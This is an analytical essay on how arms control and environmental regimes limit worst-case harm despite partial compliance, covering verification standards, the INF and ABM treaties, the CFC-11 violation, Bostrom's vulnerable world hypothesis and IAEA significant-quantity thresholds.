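# Regimes that limit worst-case harm from dangerous technologies without full compliance

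## What a regime without full compliance can aim for

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons. Iraq and North Korea broke its rules while they were parties, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Still, few states have nuclear weapons, though how much the treaty contributed to this is a separate question.

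Several international agreements on dangerous technologies seem to do some good even though some parties cheat or stay away. A regime is a set of rules, monitoring arrangements and responses that governs one technology across several states or firms. Compliance is partial when some of them break the rules, follow them only in part or stay outside the regime. Worst-case harm means the gravest outcome the technology makes possible, such as a nuclear war or a deliberately started epidemic. A significant violation is a breach large enough to cause the harm the regime exists to prevent, or to bring that harm within reach. Filing an annual report late is a breach but not a significant violation, unlike secretly separating plutonium for a bomb. The distinction matters again now that governments and companies are discussing limits on advanced AI, which some capable states or firms may never accept.

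### Keeping the rules and reducing the harm

Parties comply with a regime when they keep its rules, and the regime is effective if it makes the harm smaller than it would otherwise have been. A regime can have either compliance or effectiveness without the other. The members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their commission's quotas, as Chayes and Chayes point out in *On Compliance* (1993), but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

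The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles, shows the reverse. Hafemeister, a physicist who had handled arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, examined its record in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. A 1993 US government review counted six Soviet violations, including errors in the declared data, missiles parked just outside the agreed sites, and a ten-day refusal to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. The review also listed a larger, probable violation, in which the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. Over the same years the Soviet Union destroyed 825 launchers and 1,846 missiles, which could carry 3,154 warheads. The undeclared missiles came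 to about 4 per cent of the number destroyed. Hafemeister judged that none of the six violations mattered militarily, and attributed most of them to sloppiness and disagreement over procedure.

A treaty's effectiveness is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. A count of destroyed missiles doesn't measure this, because the Soviet Union was close to collapse and might have scrapped some of them for its own reasons. Chayes and Chayes accept compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness because negotiators usually write rules they expect to help. That seems reasonable for fisheries or sulphur emissions, where the harm is roughly the sum of many small contributions, but compliance is a poor guide to effectiveness when one breach in a hundred may account for nearly all the danger.

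### The American verification standard

No arms control treaty is fully verifiable in the everyday sense, and the United States has long judged treaties by a test that tolerates some undetected cheating. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service briefing from December 2011, officials have called a treaty verifiable if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

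This test depends mostly on time. The response window is the period between the start of a violation and the last point at which a response can still prevent its effect. Suppose that a hidden programme needs five years to produce enough missiles to matter, and that the other side needs two years to deploy a response. The window is then three years, and monitoring that reveals the programme after four years has failed, however certain the finding. Negotiators can help by making detection faster and by choosing rules that force a cheater to take more steps. A government can also keep forces in reserve so that it can respond faster.

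The standard was first called "adequate verification" in the 1970s, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. Congress wrote the term into law in 1977, and Carter administration officials described it as a practical standard under which the United States should be able to identify significant attempts at evasion soon enough to respond effectively. Reagan administration officials thought this too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even when it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States would suffer politically if the Soviets seemed to violate treaties at will. Their replacement, "effective verification", required monitoring to also catch lesser violations that might call for a political response.

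The two standards differed little in testimony. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate by saying that verification should detect any militarily significant move beyond the limits early enough to deny the other side its benefit. A Carter official could have given the same definition. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated it for the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. This addition makes some sense even for someone who cares only about the worst case, since a run of small breaches may be a rehearsal for a larger one. Still, the Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice.

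Conservatives attacked the assumptions behind the older standard. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think-tank, Dewey (1987) argued that officials in the SALT years had wrongly assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations, that clandestine advantages would be too small to matter, and that a joint commission would settle complaints. His main example was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help to direct a defence against incoming missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced inward. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there.

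Dewey's more damaging point was that detecting the radar produced no swift, firm response, and Washington argued over it for years. Many analysts of the 1970s and 1980s concluded that closer monitoring would not help because the United States would lack either the forces or the will to act on what it saw. The American standard is open to this objection because it tests the ability to respond but only presumes the willingness.

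Supporters of arms control, by contrast, worried that demands for ever stricter verification could block any treaty. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, harshly criticized both experts who invented bizarre evasion schemes and enthusiasts who promised that satellites could read number plates. Frank Blackaby, the institute's director, wrote in the preface that total certainty was unobtainable, so governments had to decide what scale of evasion would matter militarily. He added that disputes about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

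There is some evidence for Blackaby's suspicion. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty that capped the size of underground nuclear tests. Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site showed that American analysts had misjudged how its geology differed from that of the American site. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, believes that politics drove the original finding. The American position on inspection is further evidence. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to nearly unlimited inspection on its own soil, the United States, which would have had to accept the same inspection, drew back from its earlier insistence on it.

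How much verification a treaty needs depends on what a violation would allow the violator to do, and that can change even if the weapons don't. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited American and Russian warheads but had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty, because it only recorded reductions both had already announced. He also said the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's, so even a Russian violation would not have required the United States to respond in kind.

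This approach comes from an arms race in which each side can offset the other's extra missiles by adding its own. If a single use of a banned technology does the damage and nothing can offset it, a response is useful only if it stops the violation before that use, which makes the standard much harder to meet.

### How much compliance is enough

American officials learned from practice that some violations are tolerable, and Chayes and Chayes turned this into a general theory. They concede that nobody can measure how far states obey international law overall, so the claims that states usually comply and that they comply only when it suits them are both working assumptions. They choose the first, mainly because it directs attention to what diplomats can improve. They also argue that governments save effort by following settled rules, shape treaties to fit their own interests before signing,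 and feel some obligation to keep their word.

On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. Many come from ambiguous language, which lets lawyers disagree in good faith about what a treaty permits. Others happen because governments lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries without the technical means to collect the data. Still other breaches occur because change takes time. A government cannot transform an industry by the day it signs a treaty, so it will appear to be disobeying the treaty if its compliance is assessed before the change is complete.

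A regime therefore needs what Chayes and Chayes call an "acceptable level of compliance". They compare this to the speed limit on American highways, where traffic averages perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police seem content. The authorities try to contain speeding, and no one expects to abolish it. Chayes and Chayes present the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Dewey cited as proof of failure, as a violation that the regime coped with. Moscow first claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, but later admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. Throughout, the United States never seriously considered leaving the ABM Treaty, because the radar did not affect the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence.

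They see limits to this tolerance. A regime might collapse after some number of defections, or after one flagrant violation by a major power, and governments that sense this point approaching tend to press harder for compliance. But they consider the acceptable level of compliance a political judgement that shifts with the treaty and the moment, and they doubt that anyone could calculate it. The speed-limit comparison also assumes that the problem is many drivers speeding a little, so it gives little help with a driver who intends to ram a school bus.

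Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but deny that the rarity of enforcement is harmless. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have hurt her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a better-funded district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to be broken. High compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties require little.

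What the school board member failed to control for was difficulty, and the corresponding quantity for a treaty is its depth: how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishment, and illustrate this with two countries that each levy a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more for the moment by keeping its own tariff up while the other cuts, a structure that game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose that a country which cheats for one period then loses the benefits of the treaty for the next $n$ periods. Cheating does not pay if

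$$U_{\text{cheat}} - U_{\text{treaty}} \le (\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^n)\,(U_{\text{treaty}} - U_{\text{no treaty}}),$$

where each $U$ is the payoff for one period and $\delta$ is the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one. As the agreed cuts deepen, the temptation on the left grows faster than the benefit of the treaty on the right, so $n$ has to rise. With $\delta$ at 0.95, a cut of 5 per cent needs a punishment of two periods. Even a punishment that never ends, which brings the sum in brackets to 19, cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The particular numbers follow from payoffs chosen for the illustration, and nobody should read them across to missiles. The direction of the result is more general, since it needs only that temptation outrun benefit.

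The arms control record gives the argument some support. The first SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at about the number that already existed or were under construction in the Soviet Union. The second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. States kept these limits without much enforcement, which is unsurprising given how little the limits required of them. The INF Treaty and START made far deeper cuts and seem to count against the thesis of Downs and colleagues. They reply that the political system that would have built the missiles was disappearing. That may be right, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because almost any deep treaty that held without enforcement came with some change in circumstances that could explain it.

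Their argument about motives is stronger. In the 1920s the Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of warships, and its parties exceeded the caps on purpose, not because the language was vague or they lacked technical skill. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth.

Both camps cite oil pollution from tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea with its ballast water, but captains ignored it, at times discharging up to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, so that oil and ballast water could not mix, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes attribute the success to visibility, because an inspector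 in port can see a tank but nobody watches a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing the owner about $20,000 a day. Since the visible equipment and the penalty were introduced together, we cannot tell which raised compliance, but the case suggests that a rule about equipment can succeed where a rule about conduct has failed.

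Average compliance is the wrong measure for a regime meant to prevent the worst outcomes, because most of the danger comes from the few violations that Chayes and Chayes accept are flagrant and wilful. They also say that patient questioning helps separate these from the rest. Such violations are most likely where a rule forbids something that a government badly wants, which is the deep case in which Downs and colleagues expect goodwill to fail. Downs and colleagues are more persuasive, at least about the regime's central prohibition, but Chayes and Chayes offer better advice for everything else. Most alarms will turn out to be misreadings, late paperwork or weak administration, and a regime whose members treat each of them as treachery will collapse before it can catch a wilful violation.

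Neither side overstates what enforcement can do. Even Downs and colleagues write that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They also say a regime may have to choose between deep limits and a large membership, but that they do not know whether this is true.

### Four ways to make the worst outcome less likely

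A regime that cannot prevent every violation can still reduce the number of attempts, limit the size of violations, delay them and provide earlier warning. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes the purpose of verification as deterring cheating, making it more complicated and expensive, or making its detection more timely.

The most familiar aim is to reduce the number of attempts. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan had programmes to build reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and both ended them under American pressure. Counts of violations leave out governments that give up at that stage, so this benefit is easy to overlook and hard to prove.

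Violations may also be smaller, because a cheater that wants to stay hidden has to limit what it builds. Nitze told the Senate he had high confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States having a real chance of seeing some sign of it, though he did not claim that the Soviets would be unable to hide a missile. Limiting the scale of secret work helps a great deal if harm grows with scale, but very little if one hidden item is enough to cause the worst harm.

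Concealment can also delay a violator. A government hiding its work may trust the resulting weapons less, and it may have to build new facilities or alter existing ones, which takes money and time. The delay gives other governments longer to notice the programme and may outlast the leader who ordered it.

Earlier warning depends on inspectors and satellites, but also on how negotiators draw the line between permitted and forbidden activity. Because the ABM Treaty restricted where radars could be located, the position and direction of a radar in the middle of Siberia were evidence of a violation once someone observed them. Without that rule, the radar's purpose would have been ambiguous. Warning can fail even under intrusive inspection. The United States first learned that SS-23 missiles were in Eastern Europe when East Germany publicly stated, early in 1990, that it was eliminating its own.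 American inspectors were already working in the Soviet Union under the INF Treaty at the time.

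## How much harm a single violator can cause

Whether a regime can tolerate some cheating depends on how much harm individual violations add to the total, which varies greatly between technologies. The 72 missiles that the Soviet Union failed to declare made little military difference, since both superpowers already had thousands of warheads. By contrast, a few vials of secretly kept smallpox virus could start an epidemic.

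### Three relationships between violations and harm

Economists faced a similar question with public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to pay. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had traditionally measured a public good by adding up what each member provides, and he described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. In his example, the residents of a low, round island each build the sea wall along their own plot, so the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

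In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied this kind of sorting to problems between states. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the virus could spread again from any country that still harboured it. Barrett covered mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, in a separate chapter, but the same sorting can apply to it. If one violator can cause the whole harm, restraint is also a weakest-link problem, because everyone's safety depends on the least restrained party.

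For dangerous technologies, three cases matter most. Let $v_i$ be the size of party $i$'s violation. Total harm is then one of

$$H_{\text{adding up}} = a\sum_i v_i, \qquad H_{\text{past a total}} = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } \sum_i v_i > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad H_{\text{single}} = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } \max_i v_i \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the harm per unit of violation, $D$ is the catastrophe, $T$ is the total beyond which it happens, and $c$ is the smallest violation that can cause it alone. In the adding-up case, halving the violations halves the harm, and it makes no difference who commits the ones that remain.

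Some harms begin only when a total passes a threshold. Suppose a fish stock collapses if the yearly catch exceeds 100,000 tonnes, and twenty states have quotas that sum to 90,000. Together, the states can exceed their quotas by 10,000 tonnes without doing lasting damage. Each state also has a reason not to push the catch past the threshold. If a state gains 1 unit from catching an extra thousand tonnes but every state loses 10 units when the stock collapses, a state whose extra catch caused the collapse would be worse off.

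This restraint depends on states knowing where the edge is. If biologists know only that it lies between 80,000 and 120,000 tonnes, with every value equally likely, then each extra thousand tonnes in that range raises the chance of collapse by 2.5 percentage points. A state that catches another thousand tonnes gains 1 and expects to lose 0.25, so it keeps fishing, even though the twenty states together expect to lose 5. Each violation now adds to the expected harm, and states again have the usual incentive to cheat.

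When a single violator can cause the harm alone, compliance by nineteen parties doesn't help once the twentieth acts. Hirshleifer found that people neglect a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution sets everyone's level of protection, less than an ordinary public good. For example, an islander who skimps on his section of the sea wall floods his own house along with his neighbours'. But this result depends on everyone wanting to prevent the harm, so it offers no reassurance about a government that expects to gain from a forbidden weapon, or a cult that wants a catastrophe.

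Most real harms probably fall between these cases, and the harms people fear from AI may not all take the same form. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods between them and the plain sum. A simple formula for harm in these intermediate cases is $H = \left(\sum_i v_i^k\right)^{1/k}$, which is a plain sum when $k = 1$ and approaches the largest single violation as $k$ grows. With $k = 3$, ten violations of size 1 and one of size 5 produce harm of 5.13. Stopping all ten small violators would only reduce it to 5, so inspectors should spend nearly all their effort on the big one.

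### The CFC-11 episode

The best-documented recent case of cumulative harm involves trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11), a gas that manufacturers once used in insulating foam and as a coolant. It carries chlorine into the stratosphere, where the chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol banned CFC-11 production worldwide from 2010. Scientists expected emissions to decline slowly afterwards, as the gas leaked out of old buildings and refrigerators.

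In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reported in *Nature* that the fall in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed markedly after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) recounts that the data at that point indicated only that some of the gas might be coming from eastern Asia. Almost every state belongs to the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-members, so the producers were almost certainly in member countries.

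A year later Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the excess to eastern China. They measured the gas at one station in South Korea and one in Japan, then worked back to the sources using four models of how winds carry gases. Emissions from eastern China were about 7 ± 3 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. According to Caixin Global's *China continues to dispute mounting CFC pollution evidence* (2019), all four models put the largest increases in Shandong and Hebei provinces, but the team had too few observatories to narrow the search much further. Rigby and colleagues concluded that new production was the likely cause.

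Nobody has located the rest of the excess with the same confidence. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in the other regions where they had data, but monitoring stations cover only part of the world. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the protocol's members discussed building more stations at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on the arrangements.

Annual global emissions then fell by about 18 gigagrams, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, to 52 gigagrams, close to the 2008–2012 average. NOAA (2021) attributed 60 per cent of the decline to eastern China, plus or minus 30 percentage points, and concluded that the world had avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

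Publicity and Chinese government action after the 2018 exposure may well have helped reduce CFC-11 emissions, but some of the decline in production may have come before the *Nature* paper. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, had also been higher than expected in eastern China. They fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did, so production was probably declining during 2017 and 2018.

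Foam releases its gas over decades, so much of the CFC-11 the factories made hasn't yet reached the air. The stock held in products in eastern China may have been as much as 112 gigagrams larger in 2019 than before 2013, an increase equal to about two years of global emissions at the 2019 rate.

A scientist who worked on the studies told NASA that ozone recovery might have been delayed by "possibly many years" if emissions had stayed at their raised level. The actual harm was much milder. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. That is the latest assessment published in full. The executive summary of the next one is out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists the core report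 for the end of 2026. In November 2026, NOAA still described the long-term recovery as on track.

Scientists caught the violation because they were measuring the banned gas itself. They could not have noticed it by watching the ozone hole, whose size varies too much from year to year for a few years of illegal production to show. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mostly because of an unusually strong polar vortex.

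Legal emissions may do more damage than illegal ones. The Montreal Protocol lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, because its experts believed in the 1990s that well-run plants leaked only about 0.5 per cent of what they produced. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (Reimann et al., 2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6 per cent, and production for this purpose is growing. If the leaks continue at that rate, they could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

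The Montreal Protocol survived the CFC-11 violation because each year of illegal production added only a little harm, and stopping production prevented most of the harm still to come. Scientists could therefore take six years to notice the violation and trace it. A regime for a technology that does its damage in a single release would not have had that time.

### When one violator is enough

Suppose that twenty states or firms have a dangerous technology, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it in the next decade. Suppose too that these chances are independent, so what happens to one actor tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all twenty avoid it is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent. In general, for $n$ actors with a chance $p$ each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

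$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

which here comes to 64 per cent. Twenty actors who are each quite safe make for a decade that is more likely than not to end badly.

A regime could make each actor safer or reduce the number of actors. Halving either brings the risk down to about 40 per cent.

| Capable actors | Chance for each in a decade | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
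| 20 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 19 members and 1 holdout | 0.5% for members, 5% for the holdout | 14% |
| 19 members and 1 holdout | 0.5% for members, 50% for the holdout | 55% |
| 200 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 99.4% |

The two rows with a holdout, a capable actor that never joins, are the most relevant to partial compliance. If the holdout is no more dangerous than the others were originally, a regime that makes everyone else ten times safer still cuts the risk from 64 to 14 per cent. If the holdout is the reckless one, the same regime leaves the risk above 50 per cent, and persuading the nineteen careful governments to be more careful does little to lower it. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how much danger remains.

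The last two rows show that with 200 actors, halving each one's risk barely changes the result. If $p$ is an actor's chance of causing a catastrophe, its hazard is $-\ln(1-p)$. Hazards add across actors, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e$ raised to minus the total. Twenty actors at 5 per cent each have a total hazard of 1.03. Halving their risks lowers it to 0.51, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 36 to 60 per cent. With 200 actors, the same measure lowers the total hazard from about 10 to about 5, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays below 1 per cent.

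The 64 per cent is probably too high because it assumes that the actors' risks are independent. Actors may share the same faulty design or mistaken theory, and then they tend to fail together. If either all twenty fail or none does, the chance of catastrophe is only 5 per cent. In an intermediate case, the technology is equally likely to be harmless or to give each actor an independent 10 per cent risk. Each actor still faces 5 per cent overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 44 per cent. Halving each actor's risk then lowers it to 32 per cent, so the regime also achieves a bit less than it would if the risks were fully independent.

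Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one catastrophe above 64 per cent for the same individual risks. This can happen if one actor's accident would frighten the rest into stopping, which makes the failures mutually exclusive. The 5 per cent risk may also change. A government that suspects a rival of cheating may hurry its own programme and raise its own chance of disaster, so a violation can do harm even if the violator never causes a catastrophe. None of these inputs comes from data, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing which of them matter.

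### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends this reasoning to the destruction of civilization in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, and none has been black, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything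 at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and partial compliance has very different prospects in each.

Bostrom's type-1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", is a technology so destructive and easy to use that small groups or individuals could devastate civilization. He asks readers to imagine that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. He argues that only extremely effective preventive policing would be enough in this case, with surveillance and interception good enough to make the act virtually impossible. For example, if a million people each had a one in ten thousand chance of trying in a given decade, there would be about a hundred attempts on average. Even if police had a 99 per cent chance of stopping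 each attempt, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63 per cent. Reducing that to about 10 per cent would require a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt.

In a type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. For example, a nuclear state might be able to destroy its rival's whole arsenal in one strike and fear that the rival is about to do the same. Bostrom thinks reliable protection requires effective global governance, because ordinary diplomacy tends to fail when vital security interests are at stake. I am more optimistic than he is about partial compliance here. There are few actors to watch, and if each side keeps weapons that can survive an attack, a first strike becomes safe only when the total amount of cheating passes some threshold, so the regime can withstand a moderate amount.

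A regime can tolerate the most violations in Type-2b, "worse global warming". A great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom again looks to global governance, since every actor would rather leave the sacrifice to others. But no single violator can cause the disaster, so a regime can succeed by limiting the total damage, as the ozone regime did.

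The remaining type, type-0, is called "surprising strangelets" after hypothetical particles that some people feared a physics experiment might create. The technology carries a hidden danger, and whoever tries it first causes the devastation by accident. Bostrom's real-life example of such a miscalculation is the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons when its designers expected 6. Penalties are of little use here because the actor doesn't know about the danger. Partial compliance with a general rule of caution may still help if it delays the first trial until someone has found the danger.

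The most common objection is that a world authority able to watch everyone could become a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, which might be as bad as the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. Bostrom concedes the danger and does not claim that his remedies are desirable overall. By the calculation above, replacing many actors who could each cause a catastrophe with one such authority reduces the risk only if the authority is less likely to cause one than all those actors combined.

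Sceptics can also doubt that there is any technology that is both catastrophic and easy to use. Destructive technologies have so far required skill, money and organisation. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. Bostrom replies that the difficulty has been a matter of luck, since nobody knew before the work was done that nuclear weapons would be hard to build. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that no such technology exists, but it gives little help in estimating how likely one is.

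Another objection matters more for the design of regimes. The hypothesis concerns a world in which devastation is extremely likely by default, so it directs attention to remedies strong enough to reverse that. Many real dangers may involve twenty capable actors rather than a million. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 64 to 40 per cent would then be a major achievement, even though it would fall far short of safety and Bostrom's categories have no special name for it.

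### What delay is worth

A regime that only halves the hazard delays catastrophe. In the twenty-actor example, the average wait rises from about ten years to about twenty, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for fifty years rises from 0.6 per cent to 8 per cent. Those extra years matter a great deal to the people who live through them, but if the risk never falls further, catastrophe still comes eventually.

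A regime can lower the chance that the catastrophe ever happens, rather than only delay it, if something else improves in the meantime. Suppose that better defences halve the hazard every decade. Without a regime, the hazards of all future decades sum to $1.03 + 0.51 + 0.26 + \dots$, or about 2.05, which leaves a 13 per cent chance that the catastrophe never happens. A regime that halves every actor's risk throughout raises this to 36 per cent. A regime that prevents all use of the technology for ten years and then collapses does equally well, because it skips the most dangerous decade. A temporary regime can therefore be worth a lot if defences improve quickly while it lasts.

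The improvement could come from researchers, who might develop a vaccine against the agent a cheater would release or discover the hidden flaw that makes a type-0 technology dangerous. Governments might also build the monitoring or trust that a stricter agreement would need. Bostrom recommends changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the harmful ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

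The value of a delay depends on whether defences improve faster than the technology spreads. If people learn to defend against a technology only by using it, a ban also stops the learning, and ten years later the world faces the same first decade with the same 13 per cent chance. A government that negotiates a ten-year pause on a dangerous pathogen but spends nothing on vaccines has probably wasted most of the pause. The technology may also become cheaper during the delay. If the number of capable actors doubles every decade while better defences halve the risk from each, the total hazard does not fall.

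## Where to set the limit

A threshold is the quantity at which a rule begins to apply. It separates the few activities that could do serious harm from the many that couldn't, and it settles in advance which violations monitors can acceptably miss. For example, monitors enforcing a ban on all nuclear tests would have to distinguish small underground nuclear explosions from the earthquakes of similar strength that happen every day, and from chemical explosions at mines and quarries. If the ban covered only tests above 10 kilotons (the force of 10,000 tons of TNT), they could ignore almost all of this activity.

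If a single violation could cause the whole harm, the limit has to be below the smallest violation that could do so, with some margin for measurement error. If the harm adds up gradually, there is no such threshold, and negotiators have to choose how much total harm they are willing to accept.

A lower limit forbids more but is harder to monitor. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, found that nearly all experts thought the United States could monitor Soviet nuclear tests above 10 kilotons well, even against a determined cheater. Most believed that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, combined with strict rules, could lower that threshold to about 5 kilotons. Monitoring became much harder below 1 or 2 kilotons. A tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which may shrink the seismic signal by a factor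 of 70, and a suitable cavity for very small explosions can be made in many kinds of rock. The office described a phased approach, in which the two sides would start with a 10-kiloton limit, build the monitoring network needed for a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons, and lower the limit as they gained experience.

Negotiators also have to base the limit on something outsiders can observe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was using nuclear explosions to put out oil-well fires and excavate earth, and nobody could tell from the explosion alone whether it also served a weapons programme. Ifft recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the American and Soviet governments solved this by classifying explosions by location. They treated any nuclear explosion inside a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, so nobody had to prove what the tester intended.

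### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. It plans these inspections around a threshold called the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

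The uranium figure counts only the uranium-235, so one significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 125 kg at 20 per cent. Below 20 per cent, the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would normally have to enrich the material further. One significant quantity is therefore about 375 kg of uranium just below 20 per cent, three times as much as at 20 per cent, although the physics changes far less sharply at that point.

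The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". People often describe it as the amount needed for one bomb, or as the minimum amount, but Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says both descriptions are wrong. The figure allows for unavoidable losses when the material is converted and machined. If a bomb-maker starts with 8 kg of plutonium and loses a fifth of it, the finished bomb contains 6.4 kg. The figure is also not a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Inspectors' goals depend on the significant quantity, although the glossary that defines it has no legal status, according to the IAEA (2022).

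The main criticism is that the numbers are too high. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If 4 kg is enough for a bomb, a government could divert 5 kg and build one while staying below the amount that inspectors are trying to detect. Moore calls this an arguable hole in the system. Inspectors might still notice the loss, but the agency doesn't design its inspections to ensure that they do.

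Lowering the figure would be expensive. Inspectors visit often enough that nobody should be able to divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the number of inspections. The agency is chronically short of money, and its members would have to pay for the extra visits. The present threshold is therefore partly a budget decision, though it is defined in technical terms. The critics seem to be right that 8 kg is a poor guide to what a skilled bomb-maker needs. But halving it may not be the best use of more money, because extra visits to declared stocks don't help find plutonium that a government never declared.

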